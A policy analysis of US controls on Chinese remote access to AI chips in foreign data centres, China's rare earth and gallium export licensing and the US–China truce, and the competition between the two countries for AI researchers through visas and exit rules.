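Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask. BIS reviews applications case by case. The requirement applies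 wherever the data centre is, so it would cover a deal like Tencent's in Japan.

Compute is significant above a combined TPP of 12,000,000. To convert this into chips, divide by the TPP of one chip:

- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333
- B300, at about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222

A Chinese company that rents more than about three standard Nvidia racks of B300s (216 chips) is likely to exceed the threshold. The table compares the threshold with three known cases, assuming that INF Tech's chips were B200s.

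| Chips | Combined TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, used to train V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

The threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model, but clusters below it can still do useful work. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. A cluster of 757 H200s, just under the threshold, could do the same amount of computing in about five months.

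An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if their operator links them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A change of use can also require a licence. For example, a Malaysian company that buys chips to serve Malaysian banks may need one when it later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, even if it was not a party to the original export.

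Covered American chips also have no de minimis exemption. They remain controlled after a foreign company builds them into its own product, so a server maker cannot avoid the licence requirement on the grounds that American parts make up only a small share of a large system.

The rule gives a 90-day grace period only to data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese or other covered companies before 19 November. They must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". This threat could be effective, because a data centre that loses access to new American chips will soon have outdated equipment. Some shipments already on their way had a separate 30-day allowance. Some press reports misunderstood the timetable; CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), for example, applied the 90-day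 period to pending chip sales in general.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media. The exemption lets ByteDance keep renting chips to select videos for TikTok. But many of the same chips can train language models, and an outside inspector would find it hard to tell which purpose they were being used for.

A separate provision requires a licence for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft could therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a licence if it knew that the centre would rent significant compute to a Chinese company. BIS also tightened the checks that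 foundries must make on chip designers, in response to companies evading controls by ordering chips through intermediaries.

### The case for closing the rental gap

Supporters argue that it makes no sense to ban selling a chip but allow renting it. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in the controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as an important step in protecting America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Their argument is strong for training, since Alibaba and ByteDance used rented chips for this work, which Huawei's chips do worst.

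The main risk is that Chinese companies will replace rented chips with smuggled ones. Tang and Tran (2026) warned of this months before BIS acted, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank. An American-controlled provider can cut off access to a chip rented in Malaysia, but nobody in Washington can do so once a chip has been smuggled into Shenzhen. The new rule will work much better if the United States also reduces smuggling.

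Chinese companies can still use data centres inside the United States, because BIS controls exports and a chip that an American company buys for use at home is not an export. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would bring such access under export law. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not. Tan thinks that most Chinese companies have preferred other countries because American agencies can watch them more easily in the United States. Now that renting chips in other countries is restricted, more of them may accept that risk.

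### Enforcement and location checks

Cloud companies will do most of the checking and must find out who owns each customer, but a Chinese company can rent through a shell company in another country. A developer can also divide its work among several unrelated providers to stay below the threshold at each. Tang and Tran report that if a company could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower. That would bring many more ordinary customers under scrutiny. Splitting is more useful for answering users' questions, which separate groups of chips can do independently, than for training a large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

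BIS has few staff for this work. Tan cites reports from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, showing that BIS was already struggling to enforce its controls on hardware. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the new rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before. An agency with doubts about a rule may put less effort into enforcing it, though there is no evidence yet that BIS has done so.

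Location checks could make diversion easier to detect. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, which limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because congestion can delay a message. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer as long as the chip's secret key is secure and no other machine can answer for it.

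Early versions of location checks can place a chip to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not northern Vietnam from southern China. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country a chip is in, though it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, not the many older ones already in circulation, and cannot switch chips off. Tang and Tran see location checks mainly as a way to choose which sites to inspect first, for example when a group of chips stops responding. A bill in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips, but tracking features could also deter Chinese buyers from legal purchases. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, they cited American proposals for tracking.

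Location checks cannot detect prohibited rentals, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be. Regulators would need to know who is renting the chip or what they are running on it. Cloud companies have this information, but their other clients may want theirs kept private.

### The cost to the five countries

The rule affected the four Southeast Asian countries within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers there, and Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not deliver existing orders, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans for related projects. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the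 rule. Some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts issuing licences.

Before the rule, forecasters expected the Southeast Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030. According to Tan, American cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These companies can still bring in chips for their own use without the new country licence, but local operators need the licence even if they have no Chinese customers. Many local operators had also planned to repay their loans with income from five- to seven-year contracts with Chinese companies, and may now be unable to fulfil those contracts. A government that wants locally owned computing capacity therefore loses more than one that is content to host Microsoft or Google.

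BIS has warned that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls. That gives the five governments a reason to inspect data centres and share customs records with Washington, as Singapore did in the Megaspeed case. They could also turn to Chinese chips, as opponents of cloud controls fear, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand even in China.

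## China's rare earth export licences

China has its own chokepoints in the 17 metals known as rare earths and in two others, gallium and germanium. On 9 October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths, even from one foreign country to another. China suspended the measure a month later under a trade truce with the United States, before the most far-reaching clauses took effect. It has since used the measure's possible return as a bargaining tool.

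### What the metals do

An AI chip contains very little rare earth metal, but the machines that make it need several rare earths. Etching machines use plasma to cut circuit patterns into a wafer. The plasma also wears away the machine's parts, releasing particles that can ruin chips if they fall on the wafer. Toolmakers therefore coat those parts with yttrium oxide (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*). Lithography machines position wafers with motors that contain neodymium magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps these magnets strong at high temperatures. Chipmakers also use rare earths in sputtering targets, which are blocks of metal that a machine knocks atoms off to form a thin film on a wafer.

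Gallium and germanium matter more for the parts around the processor. Gallium compounds go into radio chips, power converters and the lasers that send data between servers. The US Geological Survey (USGS) reports in *Gallium Statistics and Information* that wafers of these compounds account for about 79% of American gallium consumption. Germanium goes into optical fibre, infrared lenses and some fast transistors.

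### Mining and refining

*Rare Earths*, a USGS summary by Johnston (2026), estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025. China's share is higher at later stages of production. The table also uses 2024 figures for the four main magnet metals from *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and 2025 gallium output from the USGS (2026). The figure for heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, is an estimate by the consultancy CRU, cited by 王.

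| Stage | China's share |
|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | 69% |
| Mining, magnet metals | 60% |
| Refining, magnet metals | 91% |
| Making permanent magnets | 94% |
| Separating heavy rare earths | about 99% |
| Primary gallium | about 99% |
| Refined germanium | about 60% |

Rare earths occur together in the same ore and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them takes many repeated steps. China built its refining industry over decades and banned exports of the technology in 2023, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The United States, the second-largest miner, mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025 but produced only 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals from them, up from 120 tonnes in 2021. Gallium is not mined on its own, and producers recover it mainly while refining bauxite into alumina for aluminium.

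### What Notice 61 covers

The translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sets out three cases in which a company outside mainland China needs a licence to export to a third country:

- The goods are foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets or related parts, and listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of their value.
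- A foreign producer made the goods with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling.
- The goods themselves come from China.

The third rule took effect immediately, and the other two were due to follow on 1 December 2025. As translated, the technology rule covers goods only if they also use Chinese rare earths, but *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, interprets it as applying wherever the metals came from. Under that broader reading, a Vietnamese factory that used Australian ore and a Chinese refining process would need Beijing's permission to export.

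The annex lists samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, parts and modules that contain those magnets, certain sputtering targets, the raw metals, some alloys and two oxides. It does not list finished chips, and a chip with a film made from an yttrium target is neither a target nor a part containing a magnet. Some summaries describe a broader range of goods. The IEA, for example, describes a licence requirement for any foreign-made parts, components and assemblies that contain Chinese rare earths.

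A second annex makes the limits less certain. It contains a declaration, which exporters must give to their customers. The declaration extends the licence requirement to products that customers build from covered goods, if the products work independently and listed rare earths make up more than 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials could use that wording to claim authority over complete machines.

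Suppose a motor costs $10,000 and contains a kilogram of neodymium magnet, 4% of which is Chinese dysprosium. Neodymium is not on the list of metals whose value counts, so only the 40 grams of dysprosium matter. At an assumed $300 a kilogram, they are worth $12:

$12 ÷ $10,000 = 0.12%

The motor needs a licence, but a $150 million EUV machine would have to contain $150,000 of listed Chinese metals to reach the 0.1% threshold, or 500 kilograms of dysprosium at that price. Even if the rule covered complete machines, their spare parts would reach the threshold with much less metal. The notice also does not specify which prices to use. By November 2026 dysprosium cost about 20 times as much abroad as in China, according to 王. At 20 times the assumed price, the listed metals would make up 2.4% of the motor's value, and the same magnet would bring any motor costing up to $240,000 under the rule.

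Under the notice, MOFCOM would decide case by case on exports of the listed goods for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials to make either. All the leading AI chips fall within the 14-nanometre limit. The 256-layer threshold covers NAND flash but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks far fewer layers. Exports for AI research "with potential military uses" would get the same review. The notice does not define that phrase, which could describe almost any capable language model.

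MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users, to organisations on its control and watch lists, and to subsidiaries in which they own at least 50%. White & Case thinks this ownership rule applies only to exports under Notice 61.

### The American model

The table sets the notice's clauses beside the American precedents that the law firm Freshfields identifies in *China Intensifies Export Controls over Rare Earths and Related Technologies*.

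| Notice 61 | American rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a): 0.1% of value | De minimis rule | The US threshold is usually 25%, but 10% or zero in some cases |
| 1(b): Chinese technology | Foreign direct product rule | The notice covers only rare earth goods |
| 1(c): Chinese goods resold abroad | Re-export licences | The US rules cover many more products |
| 2: subsidiaries of listed organisations | Affiliates Rule of September 2025 | The US rule extends existing blacklists |
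| 2 and 3: military users and uses | Military end-user and end-use controls | The notice applies to foreign militaries in general |
| 4: advanced chips and AI | Chip controls of October 2022 | The US memory limit was 128 layers, and the rules targeted China |
| 7: declaration to customers | Destination control statement | The Chinese version states the rare earth share |

Notice 62, a companion to Notice 61, barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare earth projects without a licence, much as the 2022 American rules also barred US citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without one. Other notices published the same day extended the controls to five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials and synthetic diamond, which wafer makers use for cutting.

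China's commerce ministry had never before applied its export controls to trade between foreign countries, according to White & Case. It would have struggled to detect a German motor maker selling to Japan without a licence, but it could have punished any company it caught by refusing it future supplies. Beijing would also have learned from licence applications who uses Chinese metals and for what, an example of the panopticon effect.

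### The truce and its extensions

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China then suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, the ownership rule that had brought Nexperia under the US blacklist. The United States also suspended port fees on Chinese ships and halved a 20% tariff it had linked to the fentanyl trade.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a longer deal, AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. Washington also extended its suspension of the shipping measures, according to Ma's *China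 extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

China's controls on gallium and germanium follow a separate timetable from those on rare earths. China began licensing exports of both metals in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM sales to China. It suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, then extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that the extended suspension also covers antimony, superhard materials and stricter checks on graphite. Exporters still need licences for gallium and germanium.

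The truce did not lift the controls that China had imposed in April 2025 on seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Beijing issued general licences to selected exporters, but supply remained erratic. China shipped about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026 and none in May or June. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence because they fear that the material will reach a restricted user.

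China also kept using its controls against other countries. It began restricting mineral exports to Japan in late 2025, after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). In July 2026 it banned sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 14 EU organisations. These included suppliers of chip materials, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

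### Fast shortages and slow refineries

The April 2025 controls affected carmakers within weeks. The IEA found that exports of the restricted metals and magnets fell sharply in April and May, and that some carmakers cut output or temporarily closed plants. Exports recovered once China granted licences, but magnets made elsewhere still cost more.

Chipmakers can withstand a shortage for longer because they need small quantities and often hold stocks. China's yttrium oxide exports to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan bought some elsewhere, but its total imports fell by about 70%. Even so, the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that the shortage had not affected production. Smaller firms earlier in the supply chain suffered first, and two North American coating companies had paused some production by February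 2026.

The shortage also affected China's own chip industry. Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku buys Chinese yttrium, turns it into coating material for chipmaking equipment and sells some of that material to China. In August 2026 its president said the company had no yttrium to spare for Chinese customers.

New refineries will take years to replace Chinese supply. Lynas, an Australian company that refines in Malaysia, plans to produce yttrium there by 2028. France's Solvay expects to receive its first raw material from Brazil for refining in the same year. The Japanese trading house Sojitz began working with Lynas in 2011 and received its first dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia only in October 2025. The United States has moved faster, but on a small scale. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026.

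According to the IEA, existing plants outside China and their planned expansions would provide only about a quarter of the refining and less than a fifth of the magnet production needed outside China in 2035. Meeting all of that demand would take about $60 billion of investment in mining, refining and magnet production. The IEA estimates that building a critical mineral refinery outside the dominant country adds between 20% and more than 150% to the cost, and that running one costs about 50% more on average. Chinese producers could also undercut a new refinery as soon as Beijing relaxed its export controls.

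The Pentagon has reduced that risk for MP Materials, which runs the largest American rare earth mine. It guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). At the 2025 average market price of $69, the government would owe $41 on each kilogram. The guarantee does not cover the heavy rare earths, over which China has the strongest hold. The United States is also seeking mineral suppliers through Pax Silica, its group of AI supply-chain partners.

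Supply is a more immediate problem for buyers than price. The IEA calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Stockpiles could carry buyers through a cutoff while refineries are under construction. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of magnet material imports by countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million, much less than the price of the materials. It also estimates that $6.5 trillion of production a year would be at risk if China applied the October 2025 controls in full. That figure is the value of output that depends on these materials, not a forecast of losses.

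### Whether the threat changed US chip policy

Rare earths gave China enough leverage to win some concessions on export controls. In late May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China while accusing Beijing of delaying rare earth licences. It lifted the restrictions in July after the two governments reached a deal, but this only restored the earlier position. Beijing gained more when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, because the suspension gave subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies easier access to American technology, though it left the limits on chip performance unchanged.

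The case of Nvidia's H20 chip is more ambiguous. When Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the administration had included them in the trade deal over magnets. His statement is direct evidence of a link, but Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales, and Lutnick had a reason to say that America had received something in return for an unpopular decision.

There is much less reason to think that China's rare earth controls led to the January 2026 rule that opened a route for H200 sales. Trump may have wanted to protect the truce, which was less than three months old. But China turned away most H200s once it could buy them, so it is unlikely to have demanded them in exchange for rare earths.

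The threat also did not stop Washington from restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad on 19 November 2026, ten days after China extended its suspension of the rare earth controls. Five days later, Beijing extended the gallium suspension anyway. The threat may have delayed enforcement in the Megaspeed case, if Trump's suspicion about Lutnick's motives is right. In December, Congress was on track to pass new limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, so Beijing may have to decide by 10 January whether to retaliate with the rare earth controls or keep them in reserve.

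## Competition for AI researchers

Many AI researchers in the United States grew up in China, so the two countries compete for largely the same people. The United States controls entry mainly through visas, and in 2026 China tightened its control over which researchers can leave. Most Chinese researchers who were established in the United States by 2019 are still there, but a growing share of younger ones never leave China.

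### Who stayed in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, sampled 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most selective AI conferences and accepts about a quarter of submissions or fewer. Of the 675 researchers, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

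That is a loss of about 2.3% a year. If these 100 people were a random sample, the true share of stayers would probably lie between 79% and 92%. The result is compatible with the older pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese students who came for a PhD stayed long term. It is still surprising, because these researchers had more reason to leave than earlier ones. Visa renewals were slow, US prosecutors had charged several Chinese scientists in cases that later collapsed, and Chinese companies had begun to offer work at the frontier of AI.

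Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or hold postdoctoral posts. A headcount doesn't measure influence, and some of the ten who went to China are unusually influential. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Another returnee founded a company, two hold senior posts at large technology companies, and five are professors at leading Chinese universities.

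The study cannot show whether the United States still attracts new researchers, because everyone in it had arrived by 2019. If Chinese students stopped coming, the country could still keep all 87 researchers, and the damage would appear only as they retired.

### How many new researchers leave China

Later NeurIPS conferences give a better idea of the newcomers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences, using the country of each person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The Economist repeated the analysis in 2026 for the 2025 conference, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports The Economist's main figures.

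| NeurIPS | Papers accepted | Researchers who began in China | Researchers working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,428 | 29% | 11% |
| 2022 | 2,671 | 47% | 28% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | about 50% | about 37% |

The share of researchers who worked in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. Among researchers with Chinese first degrees, 37% worked or studied in China in 2019, and nearly 70% did by 2025. The Economist says the 2025 figure is more than double its own figure for 2019, so its method must differ slightly from the one that produced the 37%.

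Most of China's gain came from training far more people at home. These percentages do not show that Chinese researchers have stopped emigrating. In 2019, 29% of the sample had begun in China and 63% of those were abroad, or about 18% of the whole sample. In 2025, 50% had begun in China and about 30% of those were abroad, or 15% of the sample. But the conference accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, about three times as many Chinese-trained researchers were working abroad as in 2019.

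Hardly any of the gain came from foreigners. In 2025, 37% of the researchers worked in China. Those who began in China and stayed or returned made up about 35% of the total (70% of 50%), which leaves about two percentage points for people who began elsewhere. The published figures are too rounded to give a precise number.

The share of AI researchers working outside their home country fell from 55% to 42% between 2019 and 2022, according to MacroPolo. In 2019 almost every top AI researcher with a first degree from India worked abroad, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. Better jobs at home probably explain much of the change, though the pandemic also made travel difficult.

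### What conference papers miss

The country where a researcher earned a first degree is an imperfect guide to origin. A Chinese citizen who went to university in California counts as American, and someone who left China after graduating at 22 and has held a US passport for decades still counts as Chinese. The measure also doesn't indicate loyalty or whether someone might move back.

Many of the newest researchers have not yet decided where to live. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30% in the West. A doctoral student in Beijing counts as having stayed, even if she leaves for California the following year. In China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage dataset, the 2015 cohort has 164 people and the 2025 cohort has 1,480, so people at the start of their careers dominate any snapshot of where researchers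 live.

Conference papers also leave out much of the work that companies compete over. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their best models, and an engineer who keeps 50,000 chips working together may never write a paper. Tsinghua University had more author affiliations at NeurIPS 2025 than any other institution, with Google second, but an employer cannot tell from such a ranking who can build a better model.

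When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, eight of 12 new recruits had graduated from universities in mainland China, according to a column carried by Magzter. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to senior staff at rival companies.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's papers list the people behind a leading Chinese model. In April 2025, Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of 223 of these authors in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. Only 24% had ever had an American affiliation, and most of those had spent just one year in the United States.

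A June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, extended this work to 356 authors of seven papers and could establish the career histories of 271. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China. They are also the most cited in the group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates the case when it describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China".

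Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States struggles to keep the people it trains, since 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence, because they started from people who had worked for a Chinese company. Sheehan and Zhuang started from people at American institutions and found that most were still there. Each sample favours the country it was drawn from. Johnston and Zegart also report that a longer stay in the United States did not make people more likely to remain, but only 13 of the authors had spent at least five years there, too few to settle the question.

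Their other conclusion, that a company can build a leading model with a team that mostly never trained abroad, is much better supported. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers have spent their entire careers in China, so American visa policy could not have kept them from DeepSeek.

### American visas and research security

The US government has tightened visa rules for Chinese students. In 2018 it began limiting some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields to one-year visas. A 2020 proclamation barred graduate students with links to institutions that support China's merging of civilian and military research. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields or with Communist Party connections, but that August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

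The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education's annual count. The pandemic and better Chinese universities explain part of the decline, and the count covers every subject, so it cannot isolate the effect of policy on AI. In interviews at NeurIPS 2025, included in an article carried by KrASIA, a Chinese student at Princeton was considering a job at ByteDance because "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too". A doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 70% of the AI researchers they knew stayed in the United States and 30% went back.

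After graduation, many foreign researchers need an H-1B, a visa that lets an American employer hire a skilled foreigner for several years. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1Bs, which had previously cost employers about $2,000 to $5,000. Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* explains that the order generally exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas. An American company could therefore hire a Tsinghua graduate who took a PhD at Stanford without paying the fee, but would have to pay it if it hired her directly from Beijing.

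The fee would also burden universities far more than companies that offer bonuses of $100 million. It equals 0.1 percent of such a bonus, but is more than a year's salary for a postdoctoral researcher whom a university pays $65,000. Universities train the researchers whom companies later hire.

Courts have so far blocked most of this. Twenty states sued over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, and in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). He found that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorised and that the administration had skipped the required rule-making procedure. His ruling applied nationwide (IANS, *White House Appeals H-1B $100K Fee Ruling*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling because the government had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, *US Appeals Court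 Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). A California judge has also struck down the policies that put the fee into effect (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). The government did win a case in Washington in December 2025, but the US Chamber of Commerce has appealed.

Trump renewed the order anyway on 18 September 2026, extending it to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The fee was still blocked in court at the time (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). The administration has separately proposed a regulation that would make the fee permanent, at $103,265, for new visas under the annual cap. This would follow the rule-making procedure, but it would not settle whether the government may charge such a sum without Congress's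 approval.

The clearest reported effect of the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is on large outsourcing companies, which registered 92% fewer applicants, according to PTI's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*. This is weak evidence about AI research, because these companies mainly supply programmers and support staff. The fee was also not the only change. A new selection system gives better-paid applicants more chances in the visa lottery, which should help most AI researchers. Some big employers have responded by moving work abroad. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has been expanding in India, which keeps the researchers inside an American company but outside the United States.

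Research security measures are meant to stop scientists from passing on knowledge without permission. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted researchers for espionage and for hiding Chinese funding. A 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign recruitment programmes from working on federally funded research. The threat is real, as shown in January 2026 when a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China.

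But the measures also frightened people who had done nothing wrong. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues later found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. Chinese universities were improving at the same time, so the initiative cannot account for the whole increase. The figure covers every field of science, but Sheehan and Zhuang found no comparable exodus in AI.

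In the KrASIA article, Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that he could hardly imagine theft on that scale. This is a persuasive argument against excluding Chinese researchers in general, but it is less persuasive against measures to guard a few very valuable secrets, because one stolen method for training a frontier model could be worth more than thousands of ordinary papers.

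### What China offers

China has recruited scientists abroad since at least 2008, when it began the Thousand Talents programme, which offered grants, high salaries and laboratories. American investigations later made membership risky, and China stopped publicising the programme. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor, Qiming, was offering recruits housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000).

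In a 2023 study in *Science*, Dongbo Shi and colleagues evaluated the programme's branch for young scientists. Those who accepted its offers were very good, but those who refused had been slightly more productive on average. After returning, the recruits published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. The study covered all of science and included few AI researchers, but it suggests that Chinese funding can make good researchers more productive even when it fails to attract the very best.

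Companies now do much of this recruiting. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had booths at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Companies can pay for a laboratory, as state programmes can, and can also offer researchers a role in building a model that millions of people will use.

China introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreigners with degrees in science and technology. Unlike most Chinese work visas, it does not require an employer or a sponsor. Many people saw it as a response to the American H-1B fee, which had taken effect ten days earlier, although Beijing had announced the visa in August. Some Chinese graduates complained online that foreigners would compete with them for scarce jobs.

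The visa addresses a weakness, since few of China's top AI researchers started out in other countries. But foreign researchers need much more than the right to enter. Most workplaces in China use Chinese, and the country grants permanent residence to few foreigners. No public data show that the visa has brought in a noticeable number of AI researchers.

### China's exit rules and reported practice

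New State Council rules on leaving and entering China, published in July, took effect on 15 September 2026. Citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules can be banned from leaving if their conduct may endanger China's industrial or technological security (黃, *怕都跑去美國？*, 2026). Those who engage in illegal activities abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

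Taken literally, these provisions apply to people who have broken a rule, but Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling abroad. On 28 September it reported that the requirement now also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

| | State Council rules | Practice reported by Bloomberg |
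|---|---|---|
| Who | Chinese citizens | Some founders, executives and leading staff, and some of their families |
| When it applies | After certain violations | Before any trip abroad |
| Effect | A ban on leaving | A need for approval |
| Evidence | Published rules | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |

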